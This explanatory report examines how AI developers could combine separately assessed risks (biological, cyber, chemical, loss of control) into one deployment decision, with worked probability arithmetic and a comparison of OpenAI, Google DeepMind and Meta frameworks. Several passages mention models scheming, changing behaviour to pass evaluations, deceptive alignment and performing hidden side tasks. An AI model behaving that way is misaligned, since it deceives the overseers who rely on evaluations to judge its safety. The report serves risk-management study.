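# Combining separately assessed risks into one decision to deploy an AI system

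## Separate risk arguments and the single deployment decision

Risk aggregation is the step in risk management where an organisation combines several contributors to risk into one overall picture, by arithmetic, judgement or both. It matters for general-purpose AI systems, which can write software, answer questions in biology and carry out long tasks on a computer, because their developers usually assess different risks separately. One team studies whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, another studies cyberattack, and another studies whether the model could escape human control. Each class of hazard, called a risk domain, has its own tests and its own argument. The developer then makes one decision covering all the domains, either to deploy the model, letting the public, paying customers or its own staff use it, or to hold it back.

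Developers have options between full release and no release. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) mentions gradual release, gated access and hosted access. But with any of these, the developer takes on some risk in every domain at once. A customer who buys the model for programming also gets its knowledge of biology, except for what the safeguards block.

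### Why developers divide risk by domain

Safety engineering normally starts from a product's purpose. An airliner carries people between airports, so US aviation regulators can name the event they most want to prevent, a failure that rules out continued safe flight and landing. They cap its probability at one in a billion per flight-hour (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). A general-purpose model has no single intended use. Ziosi and colleagues point out that assessors of such models must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses, and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

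Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) say in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that it is virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario one by one when many users can put a system to open-ended use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends starting with a limited and defined number of scenarios. Risk domains are a practical way to choose these scenarios.

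The domains also differ in how harm comes about. In one example from Ziosi and colleagues, a criminal group with moderate resources uses AI to harvest email addresses, generate malware and write convincing phishing messages. The AI reduces the skill and time needed at each step, so attacks on small and medium-sized firms become more frequent and succeed more often. A biological attacker needs materials and laboratory skill as well as instructions, and the model may supply only the instructions. Loss of control doesn't require a malicious user. Koessler and colleagues describe this more speculative concern as AI systems evading human control and causing large-scale harm on their own. A safeguard against one of these risks may not protect against the others. For example, training a model to refuse questions about pathogens does not stop it from copying itself to an outside server.

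Different risk pathways require different expertise. A virologist can judge whether a laboratory protocol would work but has no special insight into whether an intrusion would get past a bank's defences. The evidence also differs. For misuse, researchers can run uplift studies, which measure how much an AI system improves people's ability to cause harm. In cybersecurity, they have gone further and built numerical models. Ziosi and colleagues cite work in which researchers break attack scenarios into steps, estimate each step and combine the estimates, which they have done for nine cyber risk models. Loss of control has no relevant historical record, and it is also difficult to test for because, as Buhl and colleagues note, a system might strategically change its behaviour to pass an evaluation.

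These are good reasons for splitting up the work. They do not settle how to put the results back together.

### Risk, residual risk and the kinds of limit

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines risk by three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer consists of a scenario, its probability and its consequence, and the risk of a course of action is the full list of these answers. For an AI model, one scenario might be that a ransomware group uses the model against small firms. Its probability is the chance of this happening in a given year, and its consequence is the money lost if it does. Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common practice of defining risk as probability times consequence, because this makes a rare disaster look the same as a frequent small loss.

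They also distinguished risk from hazard, which is the source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is much riskier in a rowboat than in a liner. A model's knowledge of virology is also a hazard, and the risk depends on who can get access to it and what safeguards are in place. In their account, safeguards can reduce a risk to any level above zero.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), which comes from the tradition of safety engineering, gives an AI example. OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that a training method could cut scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims of its own, from over 10% to under 1%. The scheming that remains may form part of the residual risk that the developer accepts. These percentages measure scheming and don't show how often it would end in harm.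 In safety engineering, the risk owner is the person who must either accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it.

A safety case is the document meant to inform that choice. Buhl and colleagues define it as a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. It has four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. For instance, a developer might argue that a model customers can reach only through the developer's servers is not capable enough to help a novice build a weapon, and support this with test results and expert reviews. Typically the developer writes the safety case, an independent party reviews it, and it then goes to the decision-maker, such as a board of directors or a regulator.

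"Safe enough" implies a limit, and limits come in several kinds.

| Term | Meaning | Example for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | A level of model ability that triggers safeguards or a halt, without stating a probability of harm | If the model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, the developer adds safeguards or stops |
| Risk threshold | A limit stated as the probability of a harm of given severity over a given period | The chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million per year |
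| Domain limit | The most residual risk, or the highest capability without added safeguards, that a developer accepts in one risk domain | The yearly chance that someone acquires a biological weapon with the model's help must stay below a stated figure |
| Total tolerance | The most risk that a developer or regulator accepts from all domains together, for a stated harm, activity and period | Over a year of public access, the chance of 1,000 or more deaths by any route, from pathogen to power-grid attack, must stay below a stated figure |

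Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because they directly specify how much risk is too much, but also much harder to check reliably. For now, they recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

The same figure can be a domain limit or a total tolerance, depending on which harms it covers. The one in ten million in the table, which comes from an illustrative sketch by Buhl and colleagues, is a total tolerance if it counts deaths by every route. If it counts only deaths from biological weapons, it is a domain limit, and a developer could meet it while running any amount of risk in other domains. Buhl and colleagues allow that early safety cases might restrict their objectives to a few key risk domains and leave global risk aside.

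Domain limits are often only implicit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviewed one developer's safety framework and found that each capability threshold functioned as an unstated risk tolerance. It called on the company to state the maximum risk it would accept in each domain, ideally as a probability and a severity. This would make the domain limits explicit but would not set a tolerance for the total risk across domains.

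### An imagined release

Suppose a developer has finished training a new model and wants to sell access to it. Three teams write three safety cases.

The biology team gave volunteers without scientific training a set of planning tasks, some with the model's help and some without. The unprotected model crossed the company's capability threshold, so engineers added filters that block dangerous requests. Outside testers then spent weeks trying to get around the filters and rarely succeeded. The team concludes that the residual risk is acceptable.

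The cyber team analyzed a few attack scenarios, estimated how much more money criminals would extort each year with the model than without it, and compared the total with a dollar limit. The total was under the limit, so the team judged the risk acceptable.

The loss-of-control team had the least evidence. It tested the model for deception, described how the company would monitor the model's actions, and showed the results to a panel of experts. The panel members disagreed about the probabilities, though they all called them "low". Like the other teams, the loss-of-control team concluded in its safety case that the risk was "acceptable".

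Independent reviewers check all three documents and find no mistakes. The documents go to the chief executive, who is the risk owner and has to decide whether to release the model. Even if every team is right about its own domain, she does not know how much risk she would be accepting overall. No document gives that figure, and she cannot work it out from the three together because they describe risk in different terms. The biology team reported a capability and the filters around it, the cyber team reported a figure in dollars per year, and the loss-of-control team used an adjective instead of a number.

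She also does not know how close each team came to its limit. "Acceptable" covers a risk at a hundredth of the limit and a risk just below it. The three conclusions would read the same whether all three risks were negligible or just below their limits, although the release would be riskier in the second case. She may not know where the limits came from either. Someone may have set them together, with the total risk in mind, or each team may have asked how much risk the company could bear and taken the full amount for its own domain.

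Some risks fall outside all three documents. When a critic of nuclear risk studies said he was worried about scenarios the analysts had not thought of, Kaplan and Garrick added a category called "other" to the list and asked what probability it should have. In the imagined company, no team is responsible for "other". Each team would reasonably regard a mass fraud carried out with the model as somebody else's subject. The three teams may also rely on the same safeguard. If one filter protects against both biological and cyber misuse, a single trick that defeats it weakens both safety cases at once, and neither document has to mention the other.

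Kaplan and Garrick held that a risk is acceptable only in combination with the costs and benefits that come with it. If they are right, each team that calls its risk acceptable must be relying, openly or not, on the good the model will do. Three teams can each weigh the same medical discoveries and the same hours of saved labour against their own risk and find that the benefits are greater. The chief executive would be wrong to conclude from this that the benefits outweigh all three risks together, because the public receives those benefits only once.

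### The question and four answers to it

Whether individually acceptable risks are acceptable together is a familiar question in established risk management. For systems that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk, the European Commission's text of *Article 9* requires developers to bring both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk to an acceptable level. Signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, to determining whether a model's "systemic risks" are acceptable and to deciding on that basis whether to go ahead with it.

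Ziosi and colleagues found that developers' safety frameworks tend to accept or reject risks one at a time, and often omit or leave implicit the method for combining them and the standard the combination should meet. Part of the reason is that harms such as money lost to extortion, deaths from a pathogen, a slow erosion of public trust and a violation of privacy have no obvious common unit. Their review also leaves open whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to make the whole model unacceptable. Under some established methods it would not be, because they let an organisation offset a risk in one place with an equal or greater reduction in another.

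Putting all the risk arguments in one document does not by itself settle whether to deploy the system. Feakins and colleagues criticise proposals that split a safety case by stage of development, such as a separate case for the first phase of training, because the split obscures how the stages depend on each other. Their own worked example has a single overall goal, that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It places two hazardous events under that goal: the model's capabilities relating to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, where a model only appears to share its developers' aims. The evidence concerns how well the developer has controlled each event, so someone must still judge whether control of each is enough to meet the overall goal.

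People in AI and in older industries have taken four positions on that judgement. The first is that a developer may release a model once every risk domain is within its own limit, without requiring a total. The second is to add up the residual risks and compare the sum with a numerical limit on total risk. The third, used in nuclear safety, is to test the parts separately and also calculate a total. The fourth is to have a responsible person or body weigh all the domains together and reach an overall judgement without a total number.

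## How every domain can pass while the total fails

People can disagree about whether a developer needs to total the risks across domains. But once every team reports in the same unit, the developer can calculate how the domain results constrain that total.

Suppose the imagined developer adds a fourth team, on chemical weapons, and asks each team to estimate the probability that the model will cause a catastrophe in that team's domain during a year of public access. A catastrophe is a single event that kills at least 1,000 people. The developer sets a limit of 0.5% per year for each domain and 1% for the total. These limits are much too high for a real policy, but they make the arithmetic easy to follow. Every team estimates a risk just below 0.5%, so every domain passes.

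### What each team must report

*Risk Aggregation for Nuclear Installations*, a 2021 technical report from the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes how nuclear analysts arrive at such a figure. They estimate how often an accident begins, then multiply by the probability of each later step, given the steps before it. The biology team could do the same. It might expect two serious attempts a year to make a weapon with the model's help. If one attempt in twenty gets past the filters, and one in twenty of those ends in mass deaths, the result is 2 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.005 mass-death events per year.

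This is strictly a frequency (an expected number of events per year), but for rare events it is almost the same as a probability. If events arrive at random at a rate of λ per year, the probability of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−λt). The IAEA treats this as roughly λt when λt is below 0.1. At 0.005 events per year, the exact probability for one year is 0.499%, compared with an approximate 0.5%.

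Some figures should not be added to a total. "5% of attempts get past the filters" is a conditional probability, which applies only if someone makes an attempt. The IAEA cautions that adding conditional probabilities from different sources may be meaningless. Figures must also cover the same period before they are added. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) converts aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours to one in 114,155 aircraft-years. An estimate of risk over a model's whole lifetime would need a similar conversion before it could be added to an annual figure.

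### Bounds on the total

Imagine 10,000 equally likely versions of the coming year. Each of four teams lists the 50 versions in which its own catastrophe happens. The total risk depends on how many different versions appear on the four lists.

If the same 50 years are on every list, there are 50 bad years and the total is 0.5%. It can't be lower, because every year on any one list is a bad year. If no year is on more than one list, there are 200 bad years and the total is 2%. It can't be higher, because the lists have only 200 entries between them. In general, if the domain probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, and P is the probability of at least one catastrophe, then

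max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ).

The 1 is there because large probabilities can add up to more than 100%, and P cannot.

If the domains are independent, so that a catastrophe in one does not change the chance of a catastrophe in another, the developer can work out P exactly. A good year has to be free of every kind of catastrophe, and the probabilities of avoiding each kind multiply:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

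For four domains at 0.5%, this gives 1 − 0.995⁴, or 1.985%, almost twice the total tolerance. The plain sum, 2%, is very close to this because two independent rare events seldom happen in the same year. Analysts therefore often just add the probabilities, a shortcut called the rare-event approximation. It works badly for large probabilities. Four independent domains at 30% each add up to 120%, while the true total is 76%. The IAEA reports that the approximation becomes inaccurate in some models of earthquake damage to nuclear plants.

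This developer would meet its total tolerance of 1% only if the average bad year had at least two catastrophes. The tolerance allows 100 bad years in 10,000, and the lists always have 200 entries in total, so each bad year must appear on at least two lists on average. A weaker tendency to coincide makes little difference. If one bad year in ten had two catastrophes and the rest had one, the total would still be 1.82%. A developer that did get below 1% this way would have fewer bad years, but each would have more catastrophes on average.

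### Limits that guarantee the total

When nobody knows how the domains depend on each other, domain limits guarantee that the total risk stays within tolerance only if they add up to no more than that tolerance. Here the tolerance is 1%, so the developer could use four limits of 0.25%, or limits of 0.4%, 0.3%, 0.2% and 0.1%. P is never more than the sum of the domain risks, so it is at most 1% if every domain stays within its limit. If the limits add up to more than 1%, P could exceed the tolerance with every domain at its limit, because P equals the sum when the catastrophes never coincide.

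Knowing that the domains were independent would barely help, because it would only let the developer raise four equal limits from 0.25% to 0.251%. To justify much looser limits, the developer would need good evidence that the catastrophes tend to happen together.

The guarantee also covers only the harms that the domains cover. If the total tolerance applies to deaths by any route, the developer has to reserve part of it for Kaplan and Garrick's category "other". Giving that category an equal share would reduce each of the five limits to 0.2%. Redrawing the domains can also increase the risk allowed without anyone deciding to accept more. This would happen if the developer split the cyber domain into attacks on power grids and attacks on hospitals and gave each a limit of 0.5%.

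One domain can also fail while the total passes. Suppose the risk is 0.7% in biology and 0.05% in each of the other three domains. Biology is over its limit of 0.5%, but the four risks add up to 0.85%, so the total is below 1% however the domains depend on each other.

| Annual risk in the four domains | Domain limits of 0.5% | Lowest possible total | Total if independent | Highest possible total | Total tolerance of 1% |
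|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, 0.5%, 0.5%, 0.5% | All pass | 0.5% | 1.985% | 2% | Fails unless the catastrophes largely coincide |
| 0.25%, 0.25%, 0.25%, 0.25% | All pass | 0.25% | 0.996% | 1% | Passes |
| 0.7%, 0.05%, 0.05%, 0.05% | One fails | 0.7% | 0.849% | 0.85% | Passes |

So with limits of 0.5%, the total can fail even if every domain passes, or pass even if one domain fails. The chief executive can't use the arithmetic to decide whether to withhold the model in the last case because of biology alone. But if any single domain had a risk above 1%, the total would fail whatever the other teams found.

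### Expected losses

The expected loss is the average harm over all possible versions of the year, including the many with no harm. Unlike P, it doesn't depend on whether catastrophes coincide.

Suppose every catastrophe kills 10,000 people. Each domain then has an expected loss of 0.5% × 10,000, or 50 deaths per year, and the four together have an expected loss of 200. If the catastrophes always coincide, there is a 0.5% chance of 40,000 deaths in a year, and if they never coincide, there is a 2% chance of 10,000. The average is 200 deaths per year in both cases, because the timing of the catastrophes changes how the deaths are spread across years but not how many there are in total.

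The mathematical appendix to the IAEA's report states that the mean of a sum equals the sum of the means, whatever the shapes of the distributions and however strongly the quantities depend on each other. This rule holds for both the frequencies and the consequences of accidents.

Adding up the risks from each domain requires that nobody counts the same harm twice. If a model escaped human control and released a pathogen, both the loss-of-control team and the biology team might count the deaths. Nuclear analysts have this problem with tsunamis, which can appear in both the earthquake model and the flood model of the same plant. The categories are less settled in AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the MIT AI Risk Repository, a large catalogue of AI risks, has many overlapping entries.

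Double counting makes the expected loss too high. It also inflates the sum of the domain probabilities, but that sum is still a valid upper bound on P, so a developer that passes despite double counting would also pass without it. An underestimate of the expected loss is harder to notice. It can occur when each team estimates deaths as if its own catastrophe happened alone. If a pathogen spread while a cyberattack had closed the hospitals, more people might die than the sum of the two estimates.

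### Domains of unequal severity

Expected loss does not distinguish a rare disaster from a frequent smaller loss, as Kaplan and Garrick pointed out. The probability of at least one catastrophe gives an event with 1,000 deaths the same weight as one with ten million. When some domains threaten much worse events than others, a developer needs to know how often events of each size would happen, which it can plot as a curve of frequency against severity.

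The IAEA reproduces an early example, a graph from Farmer's 1967 proposal for deciding where to build reactors. One axis shows the size of an accidental release of radioactive iodine, and the other shows the years between such releases. A line across the graph marks the limit, and larger releases must be rarer to stay within it.

To apply the idea to several AI domains, a developer would add up the domains' frequencies at each level of severity and compare each sum with the limit for that level. The table below shows this calculation with invented figures, in expected events per 100,000 years.

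| Deaths in one event | Cyberattack | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | Loss of control | Sum | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 1,000 | 200 | 300 | 100 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 or more | 50 | 100 | 20 | 50 | 220 | 300 |
| 1,000,000 or more | 1 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 41 | 30 |

Every domain is within the limit for every size of event. The total is within the limit for the two smaller sizes but exceeds it for the largest, because biological weapons and loss of control each reach two thirds of that limit. A developer with only one limit, on events with 100 or more deaths, would have compared a total of 1,600 with a limit of 2,000 and concluded that the total was acceptable. Most of that 1,600 comes from cyberattacks, which contribute almost nothing to the risk of a million deaths.

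The table covers only single events, so it would not be enough if the tolerance applied to all deaths in a year. Two events with 600,000 deaths each would together exceed a million, although neither belongs in the bottom row. The chance of such a year depends on how often the events coincide, so the developer could not calculate it from the separate domain curves alone.

### Adding uncertain estimates

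In practice, a team will be unsure of its own estimate. It may think the risk is probably 0.1% but could be 0.5%. It can report the mean, which is the average of the possible values weighted by how likely the team thinks each one is. Or it can report a more cautious figure such as the 95th percentile, which the team is 95% confident the true risk does not exceed.

By the rule in the IAEA's appendix, the mean of the total risk is the sum of the domains' means. The 95th percentiles generally don't add this way, and their sum can be higher or lower than the 95th percentile of the total.

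In one case, two teams each think there is a 90% chance that their risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 0.5%. Each team's 95th percentile is 0.5%, so the two add up to 1%. But the total is 1% only if both risks are high, which has a 1% chance. There is an 81% chance that both are low and the total is 0.2%, and an 18% chance that just one is high and the total is 0.6%. The 95th percentile of the total is therefore 0.6%, well below the 1% sum.

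Now suppose each team thinks there is a 96% chance that its risk is 0.1% and a 4% chance that it is 5%. Because the high value has less than a 5% chance, each team's 95th percentile is 0.1%, and the two percentiles sum to 0.2%. But the chance that at least one of the two risks is high is 1 − 0.96², or about 8%. Since this is more than 5%, the 95th percentile of the total is 5.1%.

| Each team's belief about its own risk | Mean for each domain | Mean of the total | 95th percentile for each domain | Sum of the percentiles | 95th percentile of the total |
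|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (90% likely) or 0.5% (10% likely) | 0.14% | 0.28% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| 0.1% (96% likely) or 5% (4% likely) | 0.296% | 0.592% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 5.1% |

In the second case, each team can be 95% confident that its risk is far below a limit of 0.5%, but the developer can't be 95% confident that the total is below 1%, or even below 5%. The mean of the total is 0.592%, so the release would pass a 1% tolerance if the policy used means and fail it if the policy used 95th percentiles. A tolerance for the total therefore has to specify which of the two it applies to. Adding one team's mean to another team's 95th percentile doesn't help, because the sum is neither a mean nor a 95th percentile.

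In the second case, each team's mean is about three times its 95th percentile, because an unlikely but very high value pulls it up. The IAEA observes that the mean of a parameter can also lie at a very high percentile in nuclear models.

Percentiles do add when the estimates rise and fall together, as they might if both depended mainly on how well the same filter works. In general, according to the IAEA's equations, the distribution of a total depends on the joint distribution of its parts, meaning how likely each combination of values is. The teams' separate reports don't contain this information. Analysts usually run a simulation in which they draw a random value for every uncertain input, calculate the total, and repeat this many times. If two domains share an input, the analysts use the same draw for both.

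Security analysts already do something similar within the cyber domain. Jackson and colleagues describe Factor Analysis of Information Risk, a method in which an analyst estimates, as probability distributions, how often attacks occur, how vulnerable the target is and how much a successful attack costs, then combines the three by simulation. They add that some models of this type treat the inputs as independent or only weakly related. A simulation across AI domains built on the same assumption could give a precise-looking 95th percentile that was wrong, even if every team had described its uncertainty correctly.

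### Capability thresholds and verbal labels

Everything above requires numbers, but according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, developers' frameworks focus on capability thresholds. To get from a capability to a probability, a developer would also have to estimate how many people would try to misuse the model, how many of them could have succeeded without it, and how often its safeguards would fail.

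Four risks of 0.3% might each seem too small to matter, but together they could exceed a 1% tolerance. A developer who claims that a model below all its capability thresholds adds no risk worth counting is therefore estimating that risk at or near zero, and should state the estimate.

Developers often describe the harm that a threshold is meant to prevent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives the example of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold. OpenAI says that spreading the ability to create a new biological threat as severe as the most dangerous known agents could cause millions of deaths. This description includes a severity but no probability, so it would locate the harm on the severity axis of a graph like Farmer's without showing how often OpenAI would accept such an event.

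Verbal labels have a similar problem. Ziosi and colleagues report that the EU's code of practice lets developers express a risk as a single word such as "moderate", as a pair of words for probability and impact such as "unlikely" and "high", or as numerical ranges for both. Only the numerical ranges can be added up and compared with a limit on total risk. If four teams each gave a range of 0.1% to 0.2% for the probability of the same type of catastrophe, the total could not exceed 0.8%, so the developer would know it was within its 1% tolerance. If each range were 0.1% to 0.4%, the developer could not tell, because the total could be as high as 1.6%.

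If the four teams all wrote "low", whether the total met the tolerance would depend on what they meant. Four risks below 0.25% are certain to meet it together, but four just below 0.5% would probably exceed it. Replacing the words with scores does not help unless the scores stand for definite amounts of risk. On a scale where each step means ten times more risk, ten risks at level 2 are equivalent to one at level 3, but adding the scores gives 20 for the ten smaller risks and 3 for the larger one.

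A label can be useful in a total without an exact figure if the team can defend an upper limit on the risk. That limit can be generous if the other risks are small, but it still needs some basis. Jackson and colleagues find that researchers have developed increasingly sophisticated scenarios for AI catastrophes but few methods for assigning probabilities to them.

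## The case for separate limits in each domain

Nobody yet has a reliable way to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe, so any total risk calculated from such estimates is open to doubt. Supporters of separate limits therefore prefer to rely on a limit in each domain, without calculating a total. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta broadly organise their safety policies this way.

### What domain limits are good for

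A team can test whether a model is within a domain limit, at least when the limit concerns capability. For cyberattacks, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts with simple "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. If the model's success rate is below 75% in every category, with ten tries at each challenge, Meta concludes that the risk of serious intrusions is "moderate or lower". A model that reaches 75% in any category gets a provisional "high" rating and faces harder tests before Meta will deploy it. In one test, the model attacks a corporate-scale network, and a single complete intrusion that sets off no alarm can confirm the "high" rating. No comparable experiment could show whether the combined yearly chance of catastrophe from all domains is below 1%.

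Separate limits also help a team see what to fix when a model fails one. Meta gives the example of BioTIER, a test of whether models refuse requests for information that could help someone develop biological weapons. A model above the moderate level must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical methods of getting around its safeguards. If the second figure is 30%, the biology team knows it has to make the refusals harder to get around. If the team had only a combined total that was too high, it would not know this until someone broke the total down by domain.

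Separate limits also make responsibility easier to assign, because each team answers for its own result. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found accountability provisions in all of them. But developers do not divide the power to release a model by domain. At Meta, the Director of Alignment and Risk runs the whole assessment process and the Chief AI Officer approves deployment, so someone is still responsible for all the domains together.

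Separate limits also stop a developer from using lower risk in one domain to justify more risk in another. Suppose a developer's only limit is a total risk of 1% per year, and its biological risk is 0.3% and its cyber risk is 0.6%. Software companies then fix many of their vulnerabilities, and the cyber risk falls to 0.2%. The developer could now loosen its biology filters until the biological risk reached 0.7%, and the total would be no higher than before. But the software fixes would not protect anyone from the added risk of a pandemic. The developer could make the same trade without any real improvement in safety if a panel of experts lowered its guess about loss of control from 0.6% to 0.2% after a discussion, even though the model had not changed.

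Someone who cares only about the expected number of deaths may see nothing wrong with the first exchange if both kinds of catastrophe would kill equally many people. The disagreement is partly about whether it matters who bears a risk, and partly about whether the estimates are accurate enough to trade one risk against another. But refusing every trade can lead a developer to withhold a model with one risk slightly over its limit and release a more dangerous one whose risks are all slightly under their limits.

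OpenAI's handling of its model Astra shows how a limit in a single domain works. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level of cyber capability. By 1 September, according to *Path to Astra*, it had concluded that the model, given the right tools, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. That finding alone meant that Astra needed stronger safeguards, even if its results in biology had been reassuring.

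### The frameworks in force in late 2026

OpenAI has two overlapping frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, with "High" and "Critical" as its main levels. OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and said that the older document remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The table uses the newer framework, which covers more domains. The current versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's framework date from April 2026. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

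| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk domains | Cyberattack, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Cyberattack, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment | Cyberattack, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control |
| Thresholds | Three capability tiers in every domain except manipulation | Critical levels in every domain, lower "tracked" levels in two | "Moderate or lower", "high" and "critical" |
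| Condition for deployment | Safeguards bring residual risk to "acceptable levels" | Safeguards bring residual risk to an "acceptable level" for each threshold reached | Safeguards bring risk down to that of a "moderate or lower" model |
| Who decides | Company leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | "The appropriate governance function" | The Chief AI Officer, with the Director of Alignment and Risk |
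| Limit on total risk | None | None | None |

OpenAI defines its tiers by what a model could help someone do. A model reaches the second CBRN tier if it gives a person with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. One way to reach the third is to enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI has no tiers for manipulation because it considers its methods in that domain too immature, and it expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release. When deciding whether to accept the residual risk, OpenAI reviews the tiers in each domain and allows for a margin of safety.

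OpenAI is revising this system, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version of the *Preparedness Framework* was coming. But OpenAI was still using the existing kind of rating on 5 November, when it released GPT-6 Cyber only to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published later that month, describes reviews at each stage from training to public release, in which the company judges whether its "combined protections" are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. These reviews consider safeguards together, so strong isolation during training can make up for doubts about a model's aims, but they do not add up the risks that remain in different domains.

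Google DeepMind sets its critical levels at the abilities that could lead to severe harm if a model had no safeguards. Its tracked levels, new in April 2026, cover significant but less than severe harm. When a model reaches a critical level, the company adds safeguards such as monitoring and further safety training, and supports its assessment of the remaining risk with a safety case. It also recommends a level of protection against theft, which is highest for a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI. These measures aim at acceptable risk for the particular level reached, although the company says other considerations may call for stricter measures. A model that reaches none of the levels counts as acceptable.

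Meta describes twelve threat scenarios across its three domains. It rates a model "high" if deploying it could substantially contribute to any of them, and "critical" if continued development alone could do so. A model is also critical if it would be the essential factor in a scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk in the planned deployment. Before April 2026, Meta's policy was to stop development of a model rated critical and not to release one rated high. Meta now allows development or deployment to continue in both cases if tested safeguards reduce the risk enough.

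Of the three companies, Meta comes closest to having a rule for total risk. It describes its thresholds as measures of a model's "overall risk" and sets the initial rating through "aggregation of assessments" across the scenarios. But any one scenario is enough for a high rating, so the overall rating is the rating for the worst scenario. If the ratings were probabilities, this would be like reporting the largest domain risk as the total. A model that falls just short of the high threshold in all twelve scenarios gets the same rating as a model that does so in only one.

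None of the frameworks sets a limit on the combined risk from all domains. This fits Ziosi and colleagues' finding that developers often omit their criteria for accepting the combined risk or leave them implicit. Here the implicit criterion is that a model is acceptable overall if it is acceptable in each domain.

### Limits without probabilities

A developer could express its limit in each domain as a probability of harm, which would let others add the limits up. One obstacle is that the harms it wants to prevent have never happened, so their probabilities are hard to estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, calls preparing for capabilities and risks that do not yet exist a "unique challenge" for safety frameworks. Engineers can estimate how often a type of pipe breaks by counting broken pipes, but AI developers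 have no record of AI-assisted pandemics to count. They can, however, test whether a model can troubleshoot a laboratory procedure.

Meta considers many of the possible catastrophes from loss of control unforeseeable, so instead of estimating harm, it assesses whether its staff could lose the ability to evaluate a model before deployment or to monitor it afterwards. One of its tests measures whether a model can carry out a hidden side task without doing worse at its main one. This approach gives the team something definite to measure, but the results cannot be added to a number of deaths.

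Developers have made estimates despite this obstacle. OpenAI says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm in every domain except manipulation. The harms it considers include incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but its framework does not include the highest probability of such an incident that the company would accept.

For *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, reviewers at the organisation SaferAI scored twelve developers' published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The reviewers looked for a risk tolerance stated as a probability and severity. All twelve developers scored below 25% for risk tolerance, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Overall scores, which also covered areas such as governance and safeguards,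 ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

These percentages measure only whether commitments appear in a document, not how good the commitments are, whether the company keeps them or how dangerous its models are. The reviewers also acknowledge that scoring involved subjective judgement. Supporters of capability thresholds could reject the standard itself, because it penalises developers for leaving out a probability that these supporters think nobody can estimate well. The reviewers answer that a developer that states no risk tolerance still sets one through its choice of safeguards, and that outsiders then find that tolerance hard to examine.

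The scores date from 2025, so they do not cover the newer frameworks. Since then, Meta has named the officers responsible for its decisions and Google DeepMind has described its process in more detail. But all three companies still call residual risk "acceptable" without giving a maximum probability.

### Whether strict limits leave room for the total

Supporters of separate limits can argue that if the limit in every domain is strict enough, the total risk will be small, so nobody needs to calculate it. This is a reply to the objection that several acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one.

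Some of the developers' practices support this reply. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds that a model should reach before it reaches a critical level. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it lacked direct evidence but could not rule this out. If teams are this cautious in every domain, the actual risks may be far below the limits. But developers disagree about how cautious their tests are. Meta tries to elicit the most dangerous performance it can from a model without safeguards, and treats the result as an upper bound on the risk. OpenAI treats a single round of such testing as a lower bound on what users may eventually achieve, because techniques for getting more out of a model keep improving.

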